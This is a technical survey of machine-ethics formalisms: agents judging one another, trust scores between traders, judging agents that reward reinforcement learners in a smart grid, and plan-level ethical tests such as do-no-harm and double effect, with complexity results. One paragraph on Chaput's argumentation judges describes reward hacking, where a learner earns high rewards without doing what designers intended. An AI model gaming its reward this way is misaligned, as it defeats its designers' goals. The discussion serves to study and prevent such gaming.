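- If Robin is poor, he cannot give to anyone, so he judges Little John unethical for giving to Paul. He would approve if Little John robbed Prince John.
- Nobody can give to himself, so Robin never approves of a gift to Robin, however much he needs it.
- The program treats waiting as an action whose target is the agent who waits. Even under a ranking that makes all Robin's options right, Little John's waiting does not match Robin's.
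- The verdict applies to the agent and not to the act. If Little John gives to Paul and robs Marian, the gift makes him ethical, and the program has no verdict on the robbery.

Because the second rule uses `not`, missing information counts against the accused. If Robin has no record that Paul is poor, he condemns Little John's gift to Paul.

### Judging an official

Suppose the sheriff taxes Prince John. Robin holds no office, so taxing is never one of his possible actions, and he judges the sheriff unethical. He would also judge the sheriff unethical for taxing Paul, although only that tax breaks one of Robin's moral rules.

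Robin's program needs to work out what the sheriff can do. Copying the sheriff's data into it would not be enough, because the fact `collector(sheriff)` would still be about the sheriff, and the program would still conclude that Robin cannot tax. The 2017 article provides a basis for this by marking each set of actions, beliefs and rules with the agent it belongs to, so a judge can combine the sheriff's options with Robin's morals. The 2016 code already partly supports this, since its predicate `moral` distinguishes the judge from the actor, but the next rule uses only the cases where they are the same.

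The illustrative repair below adds an argument for the judge to the rules for principles and judgement. `ethicalJudgment(P,J,A,X,B)` then means that, by J's morals and ranking, doing X to B is right for A, given A's abilities and desires. P is the deciding principle.

```
verdict(J,right,A,X,B)   :- done(A,X,B),
                            ethicalJudgment(_,J,A,X,B).
verdict(J,immoral,A,X,B) :- done(A,X,B), -moral(J,A,X,B).
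verdict(J,neither,A,X,B) :- done(A,X,B), agent(J),
                            not verdict(J,right,A,X,B),
                            not verdict(J,immoral,A,X,B).
```

Each act now gets its own verdict, and the program calls an act immoral only if it can derive this from a moral rule. An act can be both right and immoral, like the starving orphan's theft of an apple. If neither Little John nor the sheriff is poor, and Robin knows nothing about their desires, he judges them as follows:

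| Act | Published rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Little John gives to Paul | ethical | right |
| Little John gives to Peter | unethical | neither |
| The sheriff taxes Prince John | unethical | neither |
| The sheriff taxes Paul | unethical | immoral |

The tax on the prince is not right, because the sheriff could have given money to Paul, which Robin ranks first. Robin could call the tax right only if he borrowed the tax office's moral rules, under which collecting what people owe might count as moral. He would then be judging with a known theory of the good, and would show only that the sheriff did his job by the standards of his office.

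### Images and trust between traders

Judging another agent is useful if the verdict affects how one deals with that agent later. The share-trading software has a practical use for such verdicts. Cointe and colleagues distinguish policies about what to trade from policies about how and with whom to trade. An asset manager in Islamic finance, for example, may exclude companies that sell prohibited goods and also prefer to deal with other Islamic agents. The exclusion requires only information about companies, but the preference requires judging other traders. An authority that monitors a market would also need to judge traders.

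In the first trading experiment, the agents judged only their own options. Two ethical agents traded alongside eight speculators and ten random traders per share. The ethical agents and the speculators used the same simple strategy to decide which trades were desirable. They bought when the average price over the last 20 minutes was above the average over the last 40, and otherwise sold. They did the reverse when the price moved more than two standard deviations from its average.

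Boissier and colleagues later let the traders judge one another, using the model that also appears in *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent builds an "image" of every other agent from the acts it has observed over some period. It classifies each act as conforming to its ethics or not, then computes

score = (total weight of conforming acts) / (total weight of all judged acts)

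The software labels a score below 0.4 "improper", a score from 0.4 to just under 0.6 "neutral", and anything higher "congruent". If the image reaches a chosen threshold, the judge adds a belief that it can trust the other agent.

Suppose Little John gives to Peter twice and then to Paul twice, and Robin judges him blindly. With equal weights, Little John's score is 2/4 = 0.5, which is neutral. If the two latest acts count double, it is 4/6, or about 0.67, which is congruent. Boissier and colleagues associate extra weight on recent acts with forgiveness. The effect of that weight depends on the order of the acts, since the same gifts in reverse order would give him 2/6, which is improper.

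The harsh default also applies to the score. An act conforms to the judge's ethics only if it is one of the judge's right actions, so a harmless act that isn't one of them lowers the score as much as a robbery does. An agent can also build "moral images", which cover only chosen moral rules, such as those about honesty or the environment. These can be more lenient, because the judge sets the lowest moral valuation that still counts as conforming.

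Moral rules can then refer to trust beliefs. For example, an agent may consider it immoral to deceive someone it trusts to be honest, or irresponsible to delegate a task to someone it does not trust. Judging is an action too, so there can be moral rules about how to judge. After a single observed act, the score is always 0 or 1, so an agent that values tolerance might apply a low moral threshold until it has observed more acts.

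Boissier and colleagues tested the images on a simulated market with random traders and three groups of ethical agents, each with a different theory of the good. After every trade, the agents received a message and updated their images of the traders involved, giving every act equal weight. A single judge gave similar scores to ethical agents with the same ethics. Some random traders dealt in only one share, and their scores stayed at exactly 0 or 1. The other scores slowly settled at values that depended on each agent's behaviour.

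An agent can earn a good image without having any ethics. For example, a random trader that only ever trades a share with an environmental label gets a perfect score. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not consider intentions. Their results also cover only the scores, not whether agents that trust on this basis choose better partners.

### When agents don't know one another's values

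Every kind of judgement except blind judgement needs data that other agents may not want to reveal. A trader has good reason to hide its strategy, and agents built by different designers may store beliefs and values in incompatible ways. Cointe and colleagues mention common knowledge, communication and inference as possible sources of this data, but their model does not cover how agents exchange it.

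One reply to this objection is that agents can declare their rules publicly. If a fund publishes its investment rules, anyone can check its trades against them, whatever its managers privately believe. Boissier and colleagues don't want to rely on communication, and propose relying on observation instead. If most of another agent's acts satisfy a rule, the observer may assume the agent follows it.

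Counting acts in this way can't always identify the rule. Friar Tuck robs nobody, so he complies perfectly both with his own rule and with Little John's narrower one against robbing the poor. Little John therefore can't tell that the friar's rule is more general. But the friar learns that their rules differ as soon as he sees Little John rob a rich man, so trust between them can be one-sided.

Beliefs are even harder to infer. A gift to Peter could come from a generous man who thinks Peter is poor, or from a flatterer who knows he is rich. If judges may attribute any belief to an agent, they can excuse almost any action.

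If an agent has made too few observations of its own, it can ask others for their images of the stranger and give more weight to informants it trusts. It may also judge an agent by its associates. In one of Boissier and colleagues' examples, the sheriff revises his judgement of Friar Tuck on learning that the friar has joined the Merry Men, although he has not seen the friar do anything new. These methods work best for frequent, public acts such as trades, and are much less useful for judging a single gift when the verdict depends on one hidden belief.

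### Judges that reward learning agents

A judge needs much less information if its task is to teach an agent the designers' values. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) uses judging agents to do this. The learning agents use reinforcement learning, trying out actions and gradually preferring those that bring higher rewards. A numerical formula usually determines the reward, but here judges with logical rules evaluate each action and send the reward. The judges need to know the situation and what the learner did, but not what it believes or values.

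The learners work in a simulated smart grid, an electricity network in which they distribute energy to meet the needs of the residents they represent. Chaput (2022), in *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, assigns each judge one moral value:

| Value | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Comfort | residents are as comfortable as possible |
| Affordability | residents do not pay too much |
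| Inclusiveness | residents have fair access to energy and similar comfort |
| Environmental sustainability | agents avoid buying energy from polluting sources |

Designers can change the values by adding or removing a judge, without rewriting the learners. Experts in energy or regulation can also read and edit logical rules more easily than a numerical formula.

Situations and actions in the grid are continuous, so there are too many to learn about one by one. Chaput's algorithms, Q-SOM and Q-DSOM, use self-organizing maps, a kind of neural network, to group similar situations and similar actions. Each agent then learns how good each group of actions is in each group of situations. In the 2021 experiments, the learners adapted to the judges' rules, even when the rules changed during the simulation. The verdicts can therefore guide learning, but a learner will adapt just as readily to a badly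 written rule.

A learner may also earn high rewards without doing what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Chaput's second type of judge, which uses arguments instead of the logical rules, helps to prevent this. In *AJAR* (2023), a framework based on this idea, each judge has arguments for and against the claim that an action respects the judge's value, and some arguments attack others. According to EthicsAI's software documentation, *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, the judge finds the arguments that hold in the situation and defend one another, then converts them into a number.

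Suppose a learner buys very little energy, but all of it from a coal plant. "It bought little" is an argument in its favour. The designer can add a second argument, "it bought only coal power", that attacks the first. If nothing attacks the second argument, it defeats the first, and the learner can't earn a good reward for sustainability just by buying less.

Combining the judges' rewards into one number hides conflicts between them. An action that is excellent for comfort and terrible for the environment may get the same total as one that is mediocre for both. In the last part of the thesis, Chaput sends the learner a separate reward for each value. The learner can then recognise a dilemma, offer the user several compromises and learn which one the user prefers in that context, since people may choose differently in winter and summer. Chaput tested this with invented user profiles, so it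 is still unclear how well the method would work with real residents.

In January 2026, *Vers l’explication du comportement d’agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) presented the newest work in this line, a project for 2026 and 2027. The project aims to use argumentation to build reward functions and explain them, including for designers who are not AI experts. The arguments can show why an action earned its reward, but explaining why the learner chose that action is harder, because the choice depends on everything it has learned from earlier rewards.

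## Judging a whole plan

Robin's ethical judgement process considers one act at a time, which goes wrong when an act matters mainly for what it makes possible. Suppose Robin takes Prince John's purse and gives it to Paul, who is hungry. On a scale explained below, the taking makes the world 2 points worse and the gift makes it 10 points better. A judge who forbids every act that makes things worse would stop Robin from taking the purse, so Paul would stay hungry. If the judge considered only the gift, they would approve of it however Robin got the purse.

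Lindner and colleagues therefore judge each plan as a whole. They formalize six ethical principles and work out how hard each one is to apply. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel had already applied several principles to single acts in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017).

### Utilities for facts and actions

The plans are in SAS+, with one value per variable. After each of the agent's actions, any exogenous actions due at that moment take place, and a short plan continues with empty actions until the last of them is over. Lindner and colleagues then add a utility function:

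u : A_endo ∪ F → ℝ

A utility function assigns a number to every action the agent can choose (A_endo) and to every fact (F). Negative utility means the action or fact is morally bad, positive means it is morally good, and zero means it is morally indifferent. The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold in it. An action's utility doesn't depend on its effects, so a modeller can rate an action as bad even if all its effects are good.

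The purse example below is an illustration and does not come from their paper. Each action consists of a precondition and its effects:

```
steal = ⟨purse=john,  purse:=taker ∧ john:=poorer⟩
tax   = ⟨purse=john,  purse:=taker ∧ john:=poorer⟩
give  = ⟨purse=taker, purse:=paul  ∧ paul:=fed⟩
```

The taker is whoever carries out the plan. Stealing has a utility of −1, taxing 0 and giving 1. Stealing and taxing differ only in this utility. Paul's being fed has a utility of 5 and his being hungry −5. John's being whole (having lost nothing) has a utility of 1 and his being poorer −1. Who holds the purse makes no moral difference in itself.

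| State | Purse | John | Paul | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | with John | whole | hungry | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| After the taking | with the taker | poorer | hungry | −1 − 5 = −6 |
| After the gift | with Paul | poorer | fed | −1 + 5 = 4 |

The goal is that Paul is fed, and two plans achieve it: steal and then give, or tax and then give.

### The six tests

In the definitions, the plan consists of the actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ and ends in state sₙ. A bad fact is one with negative utility.

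| Test | A plan passes if |
|---|---|
| Deontological | u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for each of its actions |
| Utilitarian | u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′ |
| Do-no-harm | each bad fact in sₙ would still hold at the end whichever of the plan's actions the agent skipped |
| Asimovian | for each bad fact in sₙ, no alternative plan ends without it |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | no bad fact in sₙ is a means to one of the agent's goals |
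| Double effect | it meets the five conditions below |

The Asimovian test takes its name from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot must neither harm people nor let them come to harm through inaction. The doctrine of double effect is an old principle about acts with both good and bad effects. In this version, it requires that:

1. the plan passes the deontological test;
2. at least one goal fact is good;
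3. no goal fact is bad;
4. the plan passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test;
5. u(sₙ) > 0.

Here are the verdicts for the purse. Doing nothing does not feed Paul, so it is not strictly a plan for this goal, but the tests still apply to it.

| Test | Steal, then give | Tax, then give | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Utilitarian | accepts | accepts | rejects |
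| Do-no-harm | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Asimovian | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Double effect | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The utilitarian test accepts both routes because 4 is the highest utility of any reachable state. The do-no-harm test rejects both because John ends up poorer, which would not have happened if the agent had skipped the taking. Paul's meal doesn't offset this harm because the test doesn't weigh one fact against another.

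No course of action passes the Asimovian test. Taking the purse causes John a loss that the agent could have avoided, and leaving it lets Paul go hungry when the agent could have prevented that. The alternative plans in this test don't have to reach the agent's goal, so doing nothing counts as a way to spare John. The test therefore can't help the agent choose in a dilemma, because it rejects the best option along with the worst.

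The tax route gets the same six verdicts as pulling the lever in the trolley problem, which kills one person and saves five. Lindner and colleagues contrast the lever with the footbridge version, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. The push passes only one of the six tests, the utilitarian one.

Because the tests give different verdicts, knowing which one a robot follows helps make sense of its plans. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) uses the deontological, utilitarian and do-no-harm tests for this purpose.

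### Skipping parts of a plan

The do-no-harm test reruns a plan without some of its actions to determine what the plan caused. This often leaves later actions without their preconditions. For example, if the agent doesn't take the purse, he can't give it away. Lindner and colleagues therefore modify the rule for these reruns so that the agent skips any action that has become impossible and continues with the rest.

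The test considers skipping each subset of the plan's actions, because comparing the plan only with doing nothing can miss a harm. Suppose a thief feeds Paul in the morning and takes the food back in the evening, so that Paul ends the day hungry. He would also have been hungry if the thief had done nothing. The harm appears only if we skip the evening's action and keep the morning's. An earlier do-no-harm principle for planners, which Weld and Etzioni proposed in 1994, accepts a harm at the end if it already existed at the start, so it would permit the thief's plan.

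Exogenous actions can change the verdict too. Suppose a royal collector will seize John's purse at time 2 if John still has it. If Robin steals it first and gives it to Paul, John ends up poorer, but he would have done so whichever of Robin's actions we skipped. The theft therefore passes the do-no-harm test. It even passes the Asimovian test, because Paul is fed and no plan could have saved John's money. Under both tests, it is a complete defence that someone else would have taken the money anyway, though this is a poor excuse in ordinary life.

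Every plan that passes the Asimovian test also passes the do-no-harm test, because skipping actions is one way of producing an alternative plan. Lindner and colleagues found that a plan can pass the do-no-harm test but fail the do-no-instrumental-harm test. For example, suppose a gate opens at noon if two levers are in the same position. Both levers start up. The right lever floods a field when it is down, and the miller always lowers it at noon. Robin lowers both levers at 11 to open the gate. His plan passes the do-no-harm test because the field would have flooded even if he had done nothing. But if his action had lowered only the left lever, the levers would not have matched and the gate would have stayed shut. Lowering the flooding lever was therefore a means to his goal, so the plan fails the do-no-instrumental-harm test.

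### Means or side effect

Formally, a fact m is a means to a goal g if g holds at the end of the plan and deleting m from the effects of some set of the plan's actions would make g false at the end. The actions themselves stay in the plan.

The words "some set" are needed because deleting an effect from a single action, or from every action, does not always show that the effect matters. If a plan switches on an electric light and lights a candle so that people can see an object in the room, deleting the illumination from one action changes nothing, because the other still lights the room. We have to delete it from both. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting the effects of both presses leaves the light in the same final state, while deleting the effect of only one changes that state and shows that the presses matter.

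In the purse example, the verdict depends on how the modeller writes the precondition for giving. Here are two versions:

```
purse encoding:  give = ⟨purse=taker, purse:=paul ∧ paul:=fed⟩
loss encoding:   give = ⟨john=poorer, purse:=paul ∧ paul:=fed⟩
```

John becomes poorer at the same moment as the taker gets the purse, so both encodings have the same three reachable states, and the same two plans feed Paul (the loss encoding also allows pointless repetitions of the gift). If we delete the effect `john:=poorer` from the tax, the taker in the purse encoding still has the purse and gives it to Paul, who eats, but in the loss encoding the gift is impossible because John hasn't become poorer, and Paul stays hungry.

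| | Purse encoding | Loss encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Paul is fed without John's loss | yes | no |
| John's loss is | a side effect | a means |
| Double effect, tax then give | accepts | rejects |

The plan looks the same to an observer in these two worlds, yet the doctrine of double effect permits the tax in one and forbids it in the other. The purse encoding is the better description, because a person must have something in hand to give it away, whether or not anyone is poorer. A modeller can catch such mistakes by asking, for every precondition, whether the action would become impossible if that fact alone were different.

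In the published footbridge model, whether the large man's death counts as a means depends on how the variables are chosen. The model has one variable for the man, with the values "on the bridge" and "dead on the track". If the second value is deleted from the push's effects, he stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death counts as a means. But a modeller could use one variable for whether something blocks the track and another for whether the man is alive. Deleting only his death would then leave his body in the trolley's path, so his death would be a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, since the death and the blocking of the track are hard to separate. The push would still be impermissible under double effect, but only because the modeller gave pushing itself a utility of −1.

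The verdict can also depend on where the modeller puts the negative number. In one HERA example, a care robot lies to an elderly man, Mr Smith, telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He exercises, and his health improves. The modeller can assign −1 either to Mr Smith's false belief or to the act of lying. Double effect rejects the lie both times, in the first case because the false belief is a means to his health and in the second because the act is bad in itself. A purely deontological test would reject it only in the second case.

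### What the final state leaves out

The six tests depend only on the labels on actions and the state at the end of the plan. If Robin locked John in a cellar to get the purse and released him before giving it to Paul, John's captivity would not count against the plan. Lindner and colleagues accept harm that the agent later repairs. For modellers who don't, they suggest adding facts such as "John has been locked up", which become true when the harm occurs and stay true.

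The fifth condition of double effect has a different weakness: it compares the utility of the final state with zero rather than with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Marian is ill throughout, which is worth −5. Neither route affects her illness, but the final utility falls from 4 to −1, so double effect now rejects the tax plan. The utilitarian verdict is unchanged, because her illness lowers the utility of every state equally. Conversely, a good background fact worth 10 could let a seriously harmful plan pass the condition. A modeller who wants to keep the fifth condition should leave out facts that no action can change, or subtract the utility of doing nothing from the final utility.

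### How hard the tests are

A plan with two actions has four subsets, which one can check by hand. Each further action doubles the number, and some tests also have to consider plans that nobody has proposed. Lindner and colleagues give the complexity of each test, meaning how the work grows with the size of the problem:

| Test | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Deontological | polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | co-NP-complete |
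| Utilitarian, Asimovian | PSPACE-complete |

For the deontological test, a program reads through the plan once and looks up the utility of each action.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For do-no-harm, the evidence against a plan is one bad fact and a list of actions to skip. A program can run the plan with and without those actions to check that skipping them removes the harm. But no known method finds the right list in polynomial time for every plan.

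To prove that the test is as hard as any problem in co-NP, Lindner and colleagues translate a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a plan. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of clauses can all be true together, where each clause has three parts, such as "x or y or not z". For each variable, the plan has an action that makes the variable true, and skipping that action leaves it false. Each choice of which of these actions to skip is therefore a candidate solution to the puzzle. Further actions mark the clauses that are true. A harm exists from the start, the second-to-last action removes it if all the clauses are marked, and the last action restores it. Avoiding the harm therefore requires both skipping the last action and making every clause true, so a quick method for the do-no-harm test would also be a quick method for 3SAT.

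The proof for do-no-instrumental-harm is similar but uses deleted effects instead of skipped actions. Double effect includes do-no-instrumental-harm as its fourth condition, and its other four conditions are easy to check.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding whether a planning problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class. To show that a plan fails the utilitarian test, a program can guess a better state and then a plan that leads there. That plan may be extremely long, but the program only needs to store the current state.

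The converse argument turns any planning problem into a question of whether a plan passes the utilitarian test. It adds two new facts, each with a utility of 1, and gives everything else a utility of 0. The agent can always bring about the first fact, but can bring about the second only after solving the original problem. A plan that brings about only the first fact therefore passes the test exactly when the original problem has no solution.

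For the Asimovian test, a planner searches for a way to avoid each bad fact in the final state. In the hardness proof, "the goal has not been reached" is labeled harmful. If the goal doesn't hold at the start, doing nothing then fails the test exactly when some plan reaches the goal.

These are worst-case results. They also show that an Asimovian robot has to solve new planning problems just to confirm that its own plan is acceptable, while a do-no-harm robot only has to examine variations of the plan it already has.

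### Double effect with explicit intentions

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a richer logic, with operators for what an agent knows, believes and intends. An action passes if it is not forbidden, its net utility exceeds a threshold γ, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. The paper also includes the condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but leaves it for future work because it needs difficult counterfactual reasoning.

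Their net utility counts changes rather than the state as a whole. For every moment up to a chosen horizon, it adds the utilities of the facts that the action brings about and subtracts those of the facts it ends. For taxing and giving together, this makes

(5 − 1) − (1 − 5) = 8

at each moment after the gift. Marian's illness drops out, because nobody starts or ends it. But the definition applies to one action at a time, and the taking alone scores −1 − 1 = −2 for every moment. The tax would pass only if the modeller treated taking and giving as a single action.

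The two approaches also differ about intention. Lindner and colleagues derive the agent's intentions from its goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that an agent's utilities and available actions do not determine what it intends. They imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with double effect, so checking whether a system complies requires access to its intentions as well as its actions.

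Their definition of a means removes people and things rather than effects. A harmful fact is a means if the good result no longer follows once one deletes every statement that mentions anyone or anything involved in the harm. In the lever case, deleting the person on the side track still leaves the others saved, so that person's death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, deleting the man on the bridge leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so his death is a means. John's loss would be a means in both encodings of the purse, since without John there is no purse to take. This definition tests whether the plan needs the victim, while Lindner and colleagues' definition tests whether it needs the harm. The two can easily give different results, because a robber needs his victim but does not need the victim to lose anything.

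Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a simpler rule for STRIPS-style planners, under which one effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action adds the other effect. This rule can both exclude effects that are means and include effects that are not. In the loss encoding, John's loss is a precondition of the gift, but it does not count as a means because the gift itself feeds Paul and no later action does. In the purse encoding, suppose the sheriff writes John a receipt before giving the purse to Paul, and the receipt requires that John is poorer. John's loss now counts as a means to Paul's meal, although the receipt contributed nothing to the meal. Lindner and colleagues object that the rule does not account for the way different actions can serve different parts of a goal, or for cases where several actions are a cause only in combination.

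Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the full logic on a lever case and a footbridge case, each with two people in danger instead of the usual five. As expected, pulling the lever passed and pushing someone off the footbridge failed. Simulating the events took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds. Checking whether the death was a means of saving the two people took another 0.49 seconds for the lever case and 0.055 seconds for the footbridge case.

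### Values that cover the whole course of events

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses formulas of linear temporal logic instead of utilities. Each formula expresses a value and can describe a whole sequence of states. G φ means that φ holds from now on, and F φ means that it holds at some point. "John is never locked up" becomes G ¬locked(john), and a plan that locks him up for an hour violates it even if he is free at the end.

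The agent's values are grouped into ranked sets. Two plans are compared first by which values they satisfy in the highest set. If one plan satisfies every value the other does and at least one more, it is better. If both satisfy the same values, the comparison moves to the next set. If each plan satisfies a value that the other doesn't, the two are incomparable. A variant avoids most such cases by counting how many values each plan satisfies in each set.

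The agent's desires form one more set, and a number called the degree of morality determines its place in the ranking. In the example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and the next is never to annoy anyone. Its desires are to arrive and to arrive without delay.

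| Degree of morality | Place of the desires | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | below both values | ask | ask |
| 2 | between the values | horn | ask |
| 1 | above both values | horn | horn |

Setting 2 suits an urgent delivery, and Grandi and colleagues would rule out setting 1 for this robot. The numbers serve a similar purpose to Robin's ranking of ethical principles, but they apply to complete plans.

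The formulas describe states, not actions, so an act itself can matter only if a fact in the state records it. The robot's model includes facts such as "annoyed" for this purpose. In the purse example, stealing would need an effect such as `stolen`, and G ¬stolen would then favour the tax. The agent would tax John and feed Paul if F fed(paul) ranked highest, and would do nothing if "John never becomes poorer" ranked highest. When no plan can satisfy every value, which Grandi and colleagues call a moral conflict, the ranking still selects an option, unlike the Asimovian test.

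Comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, and the result can be explained briefly because a single set of values always determines it. Deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and so is recognising a moral conflict. The approach doesn't represent causing harm or using harm as a means, and values that can be satisfied to different degrees are hard to express in it. Grandi, Lorini and Parker later extended it in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* to agents whose results depend on what others do.

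### Planners that look for permissible plans

Testing finished plans is of little use if the planner keeps proposing bad ones. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, built the do-no-harm test into Fast Downward, a widely used planning program. An ordinary search of this kind first explores the partial plans for which the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost is lowest. Benninger added a penalty for avoidable harm:

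f(n) = g(n) + ω · m(n) + h(n)

Here g is the cost so far, h is the estimate, and ω is a weight such as 10. The term m is the largest number of bad facts in the current state that the agent could have avoided by skipping some of the plan's actions. The planner can't discard a partial plan just because it is harmful, since a later action may repair the harm, but it rejects any finished plan that fails the test.

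The test problems come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat, which dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and trains, which crash into crates left on the track. The table gives results for three search methods with the same estimate h:

| Problem | Steps: ordinary / harmless plan | Ordinary search | Test at every state | Test on finished plans only |
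|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 10 | 0.006 s | 0.429 s | 0.010 s |
| 2 | 7 / 9 | 0.001 s | 0.767 s | 0.040 s |
| 3 | 5 / 22 | 0.003 s | over an hour | 0.629 s |
| 4 | 5 / 22 | 0.003 s | over an hour | 809 s |

Problems 3 and 4 have the same map and need equally long plans, but problem 4 includes a train crash that nobody can prevent. In problem 3, the harmless plan ends without any bad fact, so there is nothing to check. In problem 4, the planner has to confirm that the player did not cause the crash, which is slow because a 22-step plan has 2²² = 4,194,304 subsets of actions. Harmful plans are usually quick to reject, because comparing them with doing nothing is often enough. Benninger also tried a rough version of m that counts every bad fact, whether avoidable or not. It solved problem 3 in 0.213 seconds and problem 4 in 775 seconds.

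The encoding also caused trouble here. Fast Downward turns "move right" into separate actions such as "move right from square 1 to square 2". If we skip one move, the player is in the wrong place for the next, so the rerun skips that move too, and the following ones often fail in the same way. Such a rerun may miss a way of avoiding the harm, and the planner could then accept a plan that the definition forbids. Rewriting the actions so that "move right" applies from any square solved this problem, but it raised the time for translating the puzzle from 0.07 seconds to 32.9 seconds.

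The do-no-harm test gives an odd result in Benninger's example. A crate is on the track from the start, and the player's plan moves a different crate without touching it. If he did nothing, the train would crash. But if he skipped only his first step, his remaining moves would push the crate off the track, so under the test he is to blame for the crash. Checking every subset of the plan's actions detects the harm when a thief feeds Paul and then takes the food back, but it also creates a duty to rescue whenever leaving out some of the agent's moves would turn the rest into a rescue.

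Planners can avoid these reruns by turning moral rules into costs, much like the penalties for traffic violations. In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco 2025), a language model drafts rules for a particular planning problem from principles such as beneficence and privacy. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of their good and bad features from 1 to 5. The language model then writes the rules as code, which a compiler turns into action costs for the planner Fast Downward. The user sees the resulting plan next to one made without the rules. In an earlier evaluation of the method, 82.2 percent of attempts to generate code succeeded. Zhong and colleagues report no planning times. Using costs allows an ordinary planner to take moral rules into account, but one cannot tell from a plan's total cost whether the agent used a harm as a means.

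All these planners assume that the agent knows what its actions will do. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. Hal will get a new supply in 200 minutes. Every ten minutes without insulin carries a 60 percent chance of death for Hal and a 10 percent chance for Carla. Hal may also be caught on the way to her house. Their planner produces a policy, which specifies an action for each state and time, rather than a fixed sequence of actions.

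The planner considers every way events could turn out under a policy and whether Hal would then have reason to regret choosing it. He has reason for regret if, according to some moral theory, another policy could have led to a better outcome and Hal could have expected that policy to do better. Kolker and colleagues add up the probabilities of the outcomes that give Hal reason for regret, counting an outcome more than once if he has several such reasons. They call the total the policy's non-acceptability, and the planner selects the policy with the lowest total. A stakeholder can also rank the moral theories.

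| What counts | Hal should | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Both lives, ranked equally | steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's life first | wait | 0 |
| Hal's life first | steal | 0 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing, ranked equally | steal | 0.237 |

In the first row, some regret remains because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. The ban in the last row doesn't change the decision, but it makes more outcomes hard to defend. When the rule allowed stealing with compensation, Hal left as much money as he could and the figure was 0.147. However, that run also ranked Carla's life below his.

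Each run took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, for a problem with 286 combinations of state and time. These times can't be compared with Benninger's because the problems and tests differ. A policy can have exponentially many possible histories, and the method compares them with those of every rival policy that survives a first round of pruning. Kolker and colleagues therefore expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

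## Joint actions, causes and mistaken beliefs

Most of the tests for plans treat other agents' actions as fixed, which works badly when it takes several people to cause a harm. In an invented example, a household has 100 coins and needs 50 to get through the winter, and two collectors can each take 30. Each collector can work out that his levy alone would leave the household with 70 coins, so each levy passes a test on its effects, but the two levies together leave it with 40.

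### Joint actions and transition systems

A joint action is a list with exactly one action for every agent, such as "A levies and B waits". The usual model is the action-based alternating transition system, or AATS, which van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2007), in *Social laws in alternating time*, used to study social laws. It has these parts:

S = ⟨Q, q₀, Ag, Ac₁, …, Acₙ, ρ, τ, Φ, π⟩

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
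|---|---|---|
| Q, q₀ | the states and the initial state | the household's possible balances, starting at 100 |
| Ag | the agents | collectors A and B |
| Acᵢ | the actions of agent i | levy, wait |
| ρ(α) | the precondition function: the states in which action α is possible | a levy needs at least 30 coins in the house |
| τ(q, j) | the state that follows if the agents perform joint action j in state q | two levies lead from 100 to 40 |
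| Φ, π | the basic facts, and which of them hold in each state | "the household has enough" holds from 50 coins upwards |

Preconditions here belong to single actions but effects belong to joint actions, so the modeller has to consider combinations of actions that the preconditions don't rule out. If the household had only 50 coins, either collector could take 30, but they couldn't both. The modeller can leave the function τ undefined for that joint action or decide which collector gets less than 30.

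The coin program needs a similar repair, because it computes a separate new balance for each transfer. For levies, one rule can add them up first:

```
coins(house,M-S,T+1) :- coins(house,M,T), step(T),
    S = #sum{ N,A : occurs(levy(A,N),T) }.
```

The braces collect a pair for each levy, the amount N and the collector A, and `#sum` adds the amounts. The sum doesn't use the collector's name, but without it the solver would treat two levies of 30 as the same item and subtract 30 only once. The household would then seem to keep 70 coins, and no moral test would detect any harm.

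### Labelling transitions with values

An AATS describes what agents can do but not whether doing it is good. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) adds a set of values for each agent and a function δ. For every transition and value, δ returns + if the transition promotes the value, − if it demotes it, and = if it does neither.

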